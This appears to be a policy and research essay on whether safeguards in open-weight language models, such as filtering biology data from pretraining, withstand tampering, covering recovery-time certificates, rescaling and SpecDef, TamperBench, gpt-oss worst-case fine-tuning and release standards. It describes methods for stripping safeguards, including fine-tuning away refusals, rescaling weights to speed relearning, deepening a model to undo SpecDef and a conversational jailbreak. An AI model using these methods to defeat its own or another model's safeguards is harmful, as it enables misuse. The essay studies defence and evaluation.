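Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine, might do more, because it could also make the model worse at reading medical text in a prompt. An open-book test before and after fine-tuning would show whether it does and whether the effect lasts. O'Brien wants developers of open models to invest heavily in finding such safeguards now, because he expects the science to be hard. He thinks they have only just begun to invest even in filtering.

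## Whether resistance to tampering can be verified before release

A developer with a safeguard of the kind O'Brien wants would still have to show, before publishing the weights, that it works. People who call a model tamper-resistant can mean different things. They may mean that a test found no successful attack within some budget. They may be estimating a recovery cost, as AISI did when it estimated that restoring one ability of its largest filtered protein model would cost up to $79. Or they may have a certificate, which is a proof that every attack in a stated class requires at least a certain amount of effort.

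Testing a model against attacks can't establish the minimum resources needed to undo its safeguards. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, and a successful one shows what resources are enough, though a cleverer attacker might need fewer. So tests alone don't let developers promise that misuse will take substantial resources. That would require a certificate, meaning a theoretical guarantee of the minimum. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues wrote that no existing defence against retraining came with theoretical guarantees. The best-known result on filtering also comes from a test. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models were still behind unfiltered ones after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

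### Recovery time

A certificate needs an exact measure of effort. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use recovery time, the first training step at which the model's loss on the dangerous task falls to a chosen threshold:

```
τ(θ; A)  =  the first step t at which  loss(θ_t)  ≤  ε
```

Here θ stands for the released weights, θ_t for the weights after t steps of the attack A, and ε for the threshold. The loss measures how badly the model does on the dangerous task. A description of the attack has to include its data, its optimiser, its learning rate and the weights it trains. A certificate is then a number B, calculated from something the developer can measure at release, such that

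```
B  ≤  τ(θ; A)     for every attack A in the stated class
```

A certificate that covers a wider class of attacks is more useful but harder to prove. The definition counts only training steps, so a certificate stated in dollars would also have to include the cost of anything the attacker does before training.

B can't be calculated just from the amount of information the model still holds about the dangerous subject. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of unlearning requires zero mutual information between the weights and the forgotten fact. Under simplified assumptions, a perfect filter achieves the same for the documents it removes. But in their October paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about a subject doesn't necessarily take a long time to learn it.

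### Same information, different speeds

Different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b behaves identically whether both numbers are 1 or a is 10 and b is 0.1. But if training adds 0.01 to b, the product of a and b rises by 0.01 in the first version and by 0.1 in the second, so the same change to a weight has ten times the effect on the output.

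Large networks can be rescaled this way in many places. The rescaled versions hold the same information, so a certificate based on information alone must give them all the same minimum recovery time. That minimum can't be higher than the recovery time of the fastest version, and an attacker can convert the model to that version before training it.

Recovery time has little to do with information, as a model with one parameter illustrates. That parameter, θ, is the model's answer to every question. The dangerous fact, Y, is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Training starts at θ = 0. One harmful example gives Y as the right answer, and all the harmless examples give 0. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between θ and the answer that example gives.

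With a step size of 0.5, each training step moves θ halfway towards the answer in the current example. If Y is +1, the harmful example moves θ from 0 to 0.5, and every harmless example after it halves θ again. An attacker then trains the released model on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to Y, which multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. If the attacker succeeds once the loss is at or below 0.01, the recovery time is

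```
ln( loss at release / 0.01 )  /  ( −2 · ln 0.9 ),   rounded up
```

| When the model saw the harmful example | θ at release | Loss at release | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12 |
| Third from last | 0.125 | 0.383 | 18 |
| Never | 0 | 0.5 | 19 |

The two models that saw the harmful example hold the same information, because the sign of θ reveals Y with certainty in both. Yet one takes 1.5 times as many steps to recover as the other, and the model that saw the example third from last recovers only one step sooner than the model that never saw it. The difference comes entirely from the loss at release, since each step of the attack has the same proportional effect on all three models. Counting steps can also miss an easier attack, because anyone who sees that 0.125 is positive knows the fact without any training.

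Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They varied when the model trained on a task while keeping the amount of that training fixed. When the model learned to classify news articles late in its training, it generally relearned the task faster, with the sharpest change near the end. The experiment shows that the order of training matters, but they didn't measure whether each version held the same amount of information.

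A model can hold no information about the right answer and still recover in a single training step. Suppose the input X is +1 or −1 and the right answer is X itself. The model outputs a·X, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a step size of 1 sets a to 1 and the model answers every question correctly. A certificate that relies on information alone and covers all models must cover this one too, so it cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

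The example is extremely easy because the question contains the answer and the model only has to learn to repeat it, whereas virology consists of facts that a model can't copy from the question. The proof therefore rules out a universal guarantee without showing that any particular filtered model is quick to retrain. Suppose the example is changed so that the output is a·b·X and a is 0. The model then recovers in one step if b is 1, but ordinary gradient descent never changes it if b is also 0. Both models hold zero information, so a model that holds none may recover very quickly or not at all. Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on certification and accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack.

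Removing information from a model does guarantee that an attacker must find it elsewhere. The proof assumes that the attacker already has training examples containing the answers. If neither the weights nor the attacker's text contained any information about which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, no amount of training could restore those facts. This supports the hope in *Deep Ignorance* that finding good data will be the main obstacle. But it is hard to show that the weights contain no such information. Even if a filtered model is independent of the documents the filter removed, it may have learned the same facts, or the concepts behind them, from documents the filter kept.

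### The filtered models retested

The same paper includes a new test of two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one unfiltered and one trained with the strong filter. The team rescaled some of the weights without changing either model's outputs. This took a single pass over those weights and needed no data or training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio and held out another 100 for testing. Each run lasted 293 updates, and they repeated it three times with the questions in a different order.

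| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Updates to first reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scaling | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original scaling | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With the original scaling, the filtered model ended ten points behind the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling removed that gap and could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. A difference in learning speed between the two published models therefore does not by itself show that the missing knowledge caused it.

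Rosati and colleagues go further in their introduction, calling the original findings on tamper resistance "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. They also suggest that, after accounting for this, filtering may provide little or no resistance. Their experiment is too small to support that. On the held-back questions, the filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by nearly fifteen points before rescaling and still trailed by six afterward. With only 100 questions and three runs, the true remaining gap might be larger than six points or might not exist.

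The comparison is also uneven, because the team rescaled the filtered model to learn quickly but rescaled the unfiltered model only to learn slowly. An attacker could try to speed up both, and by the paper's own reasoning the fastest version of each is what matters. If rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn faster, much of the gap between the two could return.

The attack also differed greatly from the original one. It used exam questions instead of scientific papers and took about 3% as many steps, so it didn't test what happens to a rescaled model over a full-length attack. Training on exam questions also teaches a model exam technique. The filtered model with its original scaling finished at 45.3% on the held-back questions, almost exactly the score from always picking the longest answer on the full test. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how quickly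 each model learned to take the test. The team also used plain gradient descent, and their mathematical result about rescaling doesn't carry over directly to other optimisers.

The reanalysis weakens the common reading of the 10,000 steps as a property of the weights that would hold for other attacks. That figure comes from one attack, which *Deep Ignorance* ran four times at a single learning rate. The February retest had already shown that the strongly filtered model's resistance depended heavily on the learning rate. Whether filtering leaves a lasting disadvantage after a long, well-tuned attack remains open.

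A much smaller experiment in the October paper found a larger effect. The team made a tiny language model, BERT-Tiny, unlearn how to tell two categories of news apart. In a single comparison, rescaling cut the number of steps it needed to relearn this from 280 to 25. A version that was never trained on news categories learned to separate the two in 75 steps on average, while the unlearned version took 252. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the version without this training was also much worse at the other categories, but it presumably learned faster because its general pretraining had already prepared it for the task.

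### Making a model slow to retrain

If information can't certify slow recovery, a developer could try to limit the speed of learning directly. Rosati and colleagues developed a theory of this in February 2026, under the name of convergence-rate control. It starts from a standard result about gradient descent. For a simple, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss once

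```
steps  ≥  √( 2 · L · D² / ε )  −  1
```

D is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants. L measures curvature, or how abruptly the gradient can change as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots and makes the model worse, so the attacker has to take small steps. Quadrupling L roughly doubles the number of steps.

A developer can't do much about D, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The developer could try to place the model where training gets stuck, but such traps are rare in large networks, hard to find and often possible to escape. The remaining option is to raise curvature. The team's method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges certain quantities inside the weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. It aims to make curvature so high that any learning rate small enough to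 be stable is too small to change the model.

SpecDef worked well against an ordinary attacker. The team applied it to five layers of an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B, enlarging the chosen quantities by a factor of 10,000. Every attempt to retrain the model on WMDP-Bio wrecked it within a few dozen steps, at all five learning rates. General test scores changed by about one point at most, even at far greater enlargements. But smaller enlargements could help the attacker. With the Muon optimiser, a factor of 1,000 cut the average number of steps the attacker needed at one learning rate from 316 to 140.

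That speed-up is possible because the formula gives an upper bound on the number of steps the optimiser needs to reach its target, so it may get there sooner. A certificate must instead give a lower bound, showing that no permitted attack can succeed before a certain step. Rosati and colleagues drew this distinction explicitly in October. They derive another upper bound and say that a true certificate would have to limit an attacker's progress throughout the attack, while the model's curvature and internal features keep changing.

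An attacker who understands the defence can also undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce an enlargement of M to the k-th root of M by making the model k times deeper. Tripling the number of layers, for example, reduces an enlargement of one million to 100. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters to undo an enlargement of 100,000 and about ten times as many to undo one of 10 million. Making the defence 100 times stronger therefore required the attacker's model to be only about 2.5 times larger. Even at the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

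The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, though it relies on technical assumptions about the network. The team therefore separates safety from security. Convergence-rate control can be useful for safety, where the danger is that a user removes a safeguard by accident, but it can't provide security against a capable attacker. SpecDef also blocks training on every subject, so a hospital couldn't fine-tune the model on its own records.

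For security guarantees, the team suggests looking to other fields, including encryption and hardware that can verify what it is running. Neither is ready to protect an open model. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can run encrypted models with only tens of millions of parameters, and locking a model to secure hardware would require specialised equipment that many developers may not be able to afford. Both approaches would also prevent users from running the full model independently, so it would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense.

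### Weak tests and strong attacks

Without certificates, developers have to rely on tests, which can easily make a defence look better than it is. The simplest way this happens is when a tester runs an attack at only one group of settings. In one experiment in the October paper, Rosati and colleagues made several versions of a small model, all with identical outputs and no information about the task. At one fixed learning rate, some versions recovered in a single step, one took about 300, and others didn't recover within 500. A suitable learning rate for each version would have completely removed this difference among those that could still learn at all.

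Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common set of tests for resistance to tampering. They applied nine attacks to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defences. For each pairing of attack and model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. The team scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

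The results also show that a defence can withstand a weak attack but fail against a stronger one. The team tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. The model scored 0.07 for harmfulness after that attack, but at least 0.82 after the full-strength version. A developer who published only the weaker test would mislead most readers about the defence, even if the reported result was accurate.

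Tests can also exaggerate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues let the search maximise harmfulness without regard for general ability, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with any request but be too damaged to give useful help. Tests therefore need to measure the model's general ability after the attack. They also need to measure how much ability a defence removes. One model protected with TAR resisted the worst attack slightly better than the undefended model, but even before the attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

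*TamperBench* studied defences based on refusal, so its results don't show how well a model trained on filtered data would resist tampering. Researchers could use its method on such a model, and Hossain and colleagues say their software supports this. They would have to measure whether the model knows the filtered subject instead of whether it complies with requests, and knowledge is harder to test.

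Multiple-choice exams are a poor way to test resistance to tampering, because a tester may mistake a model's skill at taking exams for recovered knowledge of virology and wrongly conclude that a defence has failed. The precautions in *Deep Ignorance* against guessable questions reduce this problem, as does fine-tuning an unfiltered model in the same way for comparison.

Even a perfect test of proxy knowledge would not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Proxy questions are useful because researchers can publish them and check one another's results. But a model might quickly relearn the public proxies and still lack the hazardous details, or do badly on the proxies and know something dangerous that the test doesn't cover. *Deep Ignorance* notes that WMDP-Bio doesn't measure the ability to assist with a biological weapon, which may also depend on interpreting images or using tools. A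 developer could test more sensitive knowledge in private, but outsiders wouldn't be able to verify the result.

Thorough testing also takes a lot of compute. Running nine attacks with 40 combinations of settings each means 360 trials per model, which is manageable at 8 billion parameters but probably not at 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers will be tempted to test a small model instead, but the results may understate how harmful a large model becomes when its refusals are removed. In preliminary tests with one of the attacks, Llama 3 reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion. For models trained on filtered data, the evidence is mixed on how the effort needed to recover the missing knowledge changes with size, and it stops at a few billion parameters. Tests on a small filtered model are therefore weak evidence about a large one.

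Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which attacks a tester must run. The choice of training data alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. Researchers also report the effort an attack takes in different units, such as steps, tokens, computing or labour, which makes their results hard to compare. Most studies focus on fine-tuning, but deleting parts of a network, merging it with another model or storing its weights less precisely can also weaken safeguards. Without common standards, developers have an incentive to adopt superficial defences that do well on tests they chose themselves.

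The hardest problem is that attacks keep improving after release, while the published weights stay the same. The rescaling attack on the two *Deep Ignorance* models, for instance, came the year after their release. A certificate would protect against future attacks only if they belonged to the class it covered. A proof about fine-tuning would not cover a user who pastes a virology paper into the prompt, because that involves no training.

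### What a developer could honestly claim

A developer could truthfully report the cost of the cheapest attack it found, as long as it presented that figure as the most an attacker would need to spend, not the least. The report would be more useful if it listed every kind of attack the developer tried, the number of settings tried for each, and the cost of data and skilled work as well as computing. It should also include how well the model worked after the attack and how an unfiltered model scored after the same attack.

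The developer would have to run these tests on the model it intended to publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and name the kinds of attack it had not tested. It could also give the weights to outside teams before the release. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages, so that a developer can learn from early users and change its plans while it still controls the model. Testers who had no part in building a defence are more likely to break it, and a failure at that stage would delay the release.

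Current evidence does not support a claim that an attacker would need at least a given number of steps or dollars, or that a model can't relearn a subject because its weights contain no information about it. The developer of a filtered model could make the narrower claim that anyone who wants to restore a particular fact will have to supply it, if the developer has checked that the model can't recover that fact after training on related material. Deeb and Roger's test checks this for selected facts. Extending it to a whole field such as virology would require showing that the model can't use the remaining training text to work out what was filtered out.

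## What "safe enough to release" means and who applies it

A developer who knows the resources needed for the least demanding known attack on its model still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Developers and researchers use at least three standards to judge this, and on the same test results, a model can meet one standard and fail another.

An absolute limit sets a fixed level of danger that the model must stay below even after the strongest feasible tampering. A marginal-risk standard compares the tampered model with what attackers can already get from other models, search engines and libraries. A recovery-cost standard accepts a model that could be made dangerous, as long as doing so would cost more than the people the developer worries about would spend.

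Write D(M) for the dangerous ability of a model M, and A(M) for the same model after an attack A. Considering only other models as the alternative, the standards are roughly:

```
absolute limit:   largest D(A(M)) over all feasible attacks A   ≤   L

marginal risk:    largest D(A(M))  −  largest D(A(N)) over all available models N   ≤   small margin

recovery cost:    cost of the cheapest A that brings D(A(M)) above L   ≥   B
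```

L is the highest level of dangerous ability the developer will accept, and B is the amount that would deter the actors of concern.

The absolute limit and the recovery cost are the same condition if "feasible" means "costing less than B", because both then require every attack that gets past L to cost at least B. In practice, developers usually assume a well-funded expert attacker when they use an absolute limit, and someone with less money or skill when they use a recovery cost. An announcement that a model passed either standard therefore means little unless it states the budget.

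### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer effectively filters virology out of an open-weight language model's training data. The model matches its rivals at programming and general science but does little better than guessing on dangerous virology. A skilled team can restore the missing knowledge for $5,000, including the cost of finding the papers, and the restored model knows as much virology as an unfiltered model of the same size. Suppose also that an unfiltered model of this size would give a novice serious help with a known pathogen, and that the developer considers such help unacceptable.

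The model does not meet the absolute limit. A well-funded attacker can afford $5,000, so the developer has to judge the model as if the filter weren't there.

Whether this model passes a marginal-risk test depends on when it is released. It passes if people can already download an unfiltered model that is just as good, because it then adds almost no risk. If the best model available is clearly weaker, it fails, because after $5,000 of work it would offer help that nobody could get before.

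Whether recovery is difficult enough for a model to count as safe depends on the attacker. A novice working alone might have the $5,000 but probably not the skill to choose the papers and run the training. A funded group could hire someone with that skill.

| Standard | Filtered model | Same model without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Fails | Fails |
| Marginal risk, equal model already available | Passes | Passes |
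| Marginal risk, no equal available | Fails | Fails |
| Recovery cost, novice working alone | Probably passes | Fails |
| Recovery cost, funded group | Fails | Fails |

The filter changes the verdict in only one of the five cases. A developer who favors filtering therefore has to argue that novices working alone are a large part of the danger, or find a way to make restoring what was filtered out much more expensive.

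Even the one favourable verdict could easily be overturned, because only one person has to spend the $5,000 and upload the restored model for everyone else to be able to download it. People already share models altered to stop refusing, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 of them, according to CBS News. Removing refusals is cheap enough for hobbyists to do for fun, and fewer people would spend $5,000 to restore a model's virology knowledge. But the developer has to consider whether anyone would restore the model and share it, which is a harder test than whether a typical attacker would. A user who pastes the relevant papers into the prompt may not need a restored model.

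### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025 on both an absolute limit and marginal risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, limited only by being unable to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

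The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking competitions, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI took its limit from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the team used o3 for comparison.

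In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It matched o3 approximately, on average, across four tests from SecureBio. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Fine-tuning hardly improved its hacking, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks and partly because the fine-tuned model's failures had general causes, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

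To assess marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of them at biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most tests, at least one of the other open models scored the same or nearly the same as the released version of gpt-oss without a browser. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what was possible.

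The comparison errs on the side of caution because the team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, whose worst case was probably higher than their scores suggest. The absolute test may understate the risk, because the team may not have found the worst case for gpt-oss. The team lists small training sets and simple tools among its limitations. It also didn't continue pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had removed, which would be the most direct way to undo a filter, and it acknowledges that doing so might have produced further gains.

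OpenAI's filtering seems to have played little part in the result. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After the team removed refusals from both, they did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues take this to mean that filtering offers no easy gains, though they suggest that an attacker might not gain much by adding the data back either. A simpler explanation is that half of a large biology collection still covers most of the subject, since important facts appear in many documents. The *Deep Ignorance* filters were designed to remove nearly every document on a narrow subject, and they had a much larger effect. OpenAI therefore judged gpt-oss safe enough mainly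 because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and that justification will stop holding as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could eventually reach the High level, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

### Three decisions from 2026

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains why Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly considered whether they would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open models. It ran its own tests, fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. One, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological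 and nuclear weapons. In the company's own tests, both models scored in line with other open models.

The company doesn't consider this comparison sufficient. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still be easier to misuse, so the company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Filtering was not part of its justification. Thinking Machines Lab is interested in whether curating pretraining data could reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

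Meta seems to have applied something more like an absolute limit when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open, tested it for the most severe risks, and found that it met the thresholds in Meta's own framework. Meta doesn't say whether those results describe the model as released or after an attempt to remove its safeguards. The difference matters because Meta encourages developers to tune the model further and advertises that it runs on two desktop computers, where no hosting company can watch how people use it.

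Meta released a model card with detailed results alongside the weights, but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it would be too late to reverse the release. Meta also could not rely on its earlier assessment of Muse Spark, introduced in April, because the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for a closed model used within Meta AI, the company's own service.

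Meta also follows a simpler rule of releasing models weaker than its best. It released Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Three Chinese open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a test of coding tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Meta could therefore have made a marginal-risk argument too, at least on coding.

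Moonshot is the only one of these companies that justified its choice by pointing to removed training data. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express reported. Despite the word "absolute", this is a marginal-risk standard, because the best existing models set the frontier. If the frontier includes closed models, the standard is also lenient, because an open model could meet it while being far better at hacking than anything people can currently download.

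If the frontier means open models, the restrictions may have kept Moonshot's published model from advancing it, though the evidence is only one internal hacking test. On that test, the version without restrictions scored above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and the published version scored below it.

None of the four companies justified its release by the cost of undoing a safeguard. Yet of the three standards, filtering changed the verdict on the imagined model only under recovery cost. A developer who spends heavily on better filtering therefore gets little credit for it under the standards companies use.

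### Whether each release justifies the next

The weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test of dangerous ability, and any score above 70 would be unacceptable. Each developer allows itself a gain of 4 points over the best open model then available, about the lead that gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. The eighth release would be the first to pass the limit, at 72, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added only a little.

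Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method and warned developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases, each a small step, could bring open models to high or critical levels. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel made a related objection to the gpt-oss decision, calling its basis "a moving target" that OpenAI had tied to its own internal framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Under a marginal-risk standard, those models then became part of the baseline, so the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others.

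One objection to an absolute limit is that withholding a model achieves little when people can download an equally good one. If Meta had kept Muse Spark Open closed, someone looking for a coding model to misuse could have taken Kimi K3, while the hospitals, small companies and researchers who wanted an American model would have lost a real benefit. For a single developer, the objection is correct, and an absolute limit doesn't account for it. A company that withholds a model above the limit when three others are already available gives up the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm.

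But the reply works only for developers who follow others. The developer whose model goes from 68 to 72 can't say that an equal is already available, only that somebody else will soon publish one. That may be true, but a few months can matter to people who are patching software or stockpiling a vaccine. And if every leading developer acts on that prediction, they help make it true.

Combining the two standards would remove most of the difficulty. Below the absolute limit, marginal risk is a reasonable guide. Near the limit, developers could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a certain date, so that the comparison captures the total increase in risk from many small steps. Someone other than the developers would probably have to choose the date and the limit, because each company has a commercial reason to prefer the latest baseline.

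Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes, for instance once organisations have patched their systems. This is a much better reason to relax the restriction than the arrival of a rival model, because improved defences reduce the damage the model can do, while a rival only reduces the developer's share of the responsibility.

### Filtering when rivals don't

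The same reasoning applies to filtering. An attacker will take the cheapest route to a dangerous model:

```
cost to the attacker  =  min( cost of restoring the filtered model,
                              cost of obtaining an equally capable unfiltered one )
```

If an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download, the second term is close to zero, so it makes no difference whether restoring the filtered model would cost $5,000 or $5 million. Better filtering would not protect against anyone who knows the other model exists.

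For biology, unfiltered alternatives probably exist. Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their biology capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models, and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, used only conversation to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. The report relies on Mindgard's own account, and a recipe can sound confident and still be wrong. But a model without knowledge of chemical weapons would have produced much less.

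One developer's filtering can still help, especially when that developer is in the lead. If the best open model lacks a dangerous ability and the nearest unfiltered rival is six months behind, filtering delays open access to that ability by up to six months, or less if someone restores it sooner. Filtering a mediocre model causes no delay. Companies have roughly the opposite incentive, because the one with the leading model has the most to lose if filtering makes the model worse at something customers want.

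Filtering a popular model also affects the models that others build from it. The Indian Express describes developers of open-weight models as competing to make theirs the default for developers everywhere. If the default were a filtered model, its many fine-tuned versions would also start without the dangerous knowledge. Someone who downloaded one for ordinary work and was later tempted to misuse it would at least have to find another model. That might deter some less determined people, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

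Finally, a developer who filters successfully shows that filtering is possible and what it costs. Governments would find it hard to require a safeguard that nobody had used on a large model. If most leading developers adopted such a safeguard, the second term in the formula would rise for future models but not for those already public, so the benefit would be limited to abilities that today's unfiltered models can't provide.

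### What companies and researchers propose

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies conceded that open weights have "real and distinct risks", but argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argued that openness makes it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities. A few days later, Dario Amodei disputed one part of their argument, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote that it "seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true", according to CBS News.

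The companies' argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it. The argument is also a reason not to remove a model's ability to attack, since defenders need that ability to simulate attacks. Moonshot's restrictions presumably made Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat worse for that purpose. The argument is weaker in biology, because knowing how to make a virus more dangerous gives a hospital no quick way to protect its patients. Filtering out that knowledge therefore hurts defenders less.

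In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues more broadly that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety" and that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is more dangerous than distributing it widely. If he is right, an absolute limit creates a danger that none of the three standards covers, because it leaves the strongest models with the companies and governments that hold them. But a balance of power works best against opponents who can be deterred or outmatched, and a lone attacker with a pathogen may be neither. Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, which suggests that it also sees limits to the principle.

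Guerra thinks that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal but finds it "unclear whether we'll ever be able to get there". She notes that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too, and recommends making every stage of an attack harder. RAND's strategy has four layers:

- managing access to information, including through safeguards on models
- keeping dangerous materials out of the wrong hands, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA
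- detecting misuse early
- responding quickly and identifying the attacker, which may deter others from trying

The layers are aimed at different attackers. Guerra says safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a state with a weapons programme, whereas early detection and attribution might. This fits the verdicts on the imagined model, where filtering helped only against the novice working alone. This also means the right limit for a model depends on the other layers. If every supplier screened its DNA orders, a model that explained a dangerous procedure would be less of a threat, and a developer could reasonably publish a more capable one.

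Like Casper and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab recommends releasing models in stages. A developer could start with monitored access, fine-tuning on its own servers, or early access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the results support it. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by using capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who could misuse them. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that would apply to all developers, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems. Some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense, though a single leak would make its weights public.

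At present, the developer usually decides alone whether a model is safe enough to release. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* reports that Meta's board now decides whether a model meets safety criteria that the board itself has approved. That takes the decision away from one person but keeps it inside the company. President Trump ordered a voluntary government review of advanced models in June 2026, but his administration missed its own 1 August deadline for announcing the details, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). Reporter.gr reports that the planned review would last 30 days. Zuckerberg objects to a fixed period and wants laboratories to share unfinished versions of their models with the government during training. Early sharing could be useful for open weights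 because nobody can recall them after release. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that the finished one has, so testing it can't replace testing the weights the company intends to publish.

### Export controls and European law

A government can control a hosted model through the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with this case and argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. With open weights, a government has to act earlier, either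 on the developer before it publishes or on what the developer needs to train the model.

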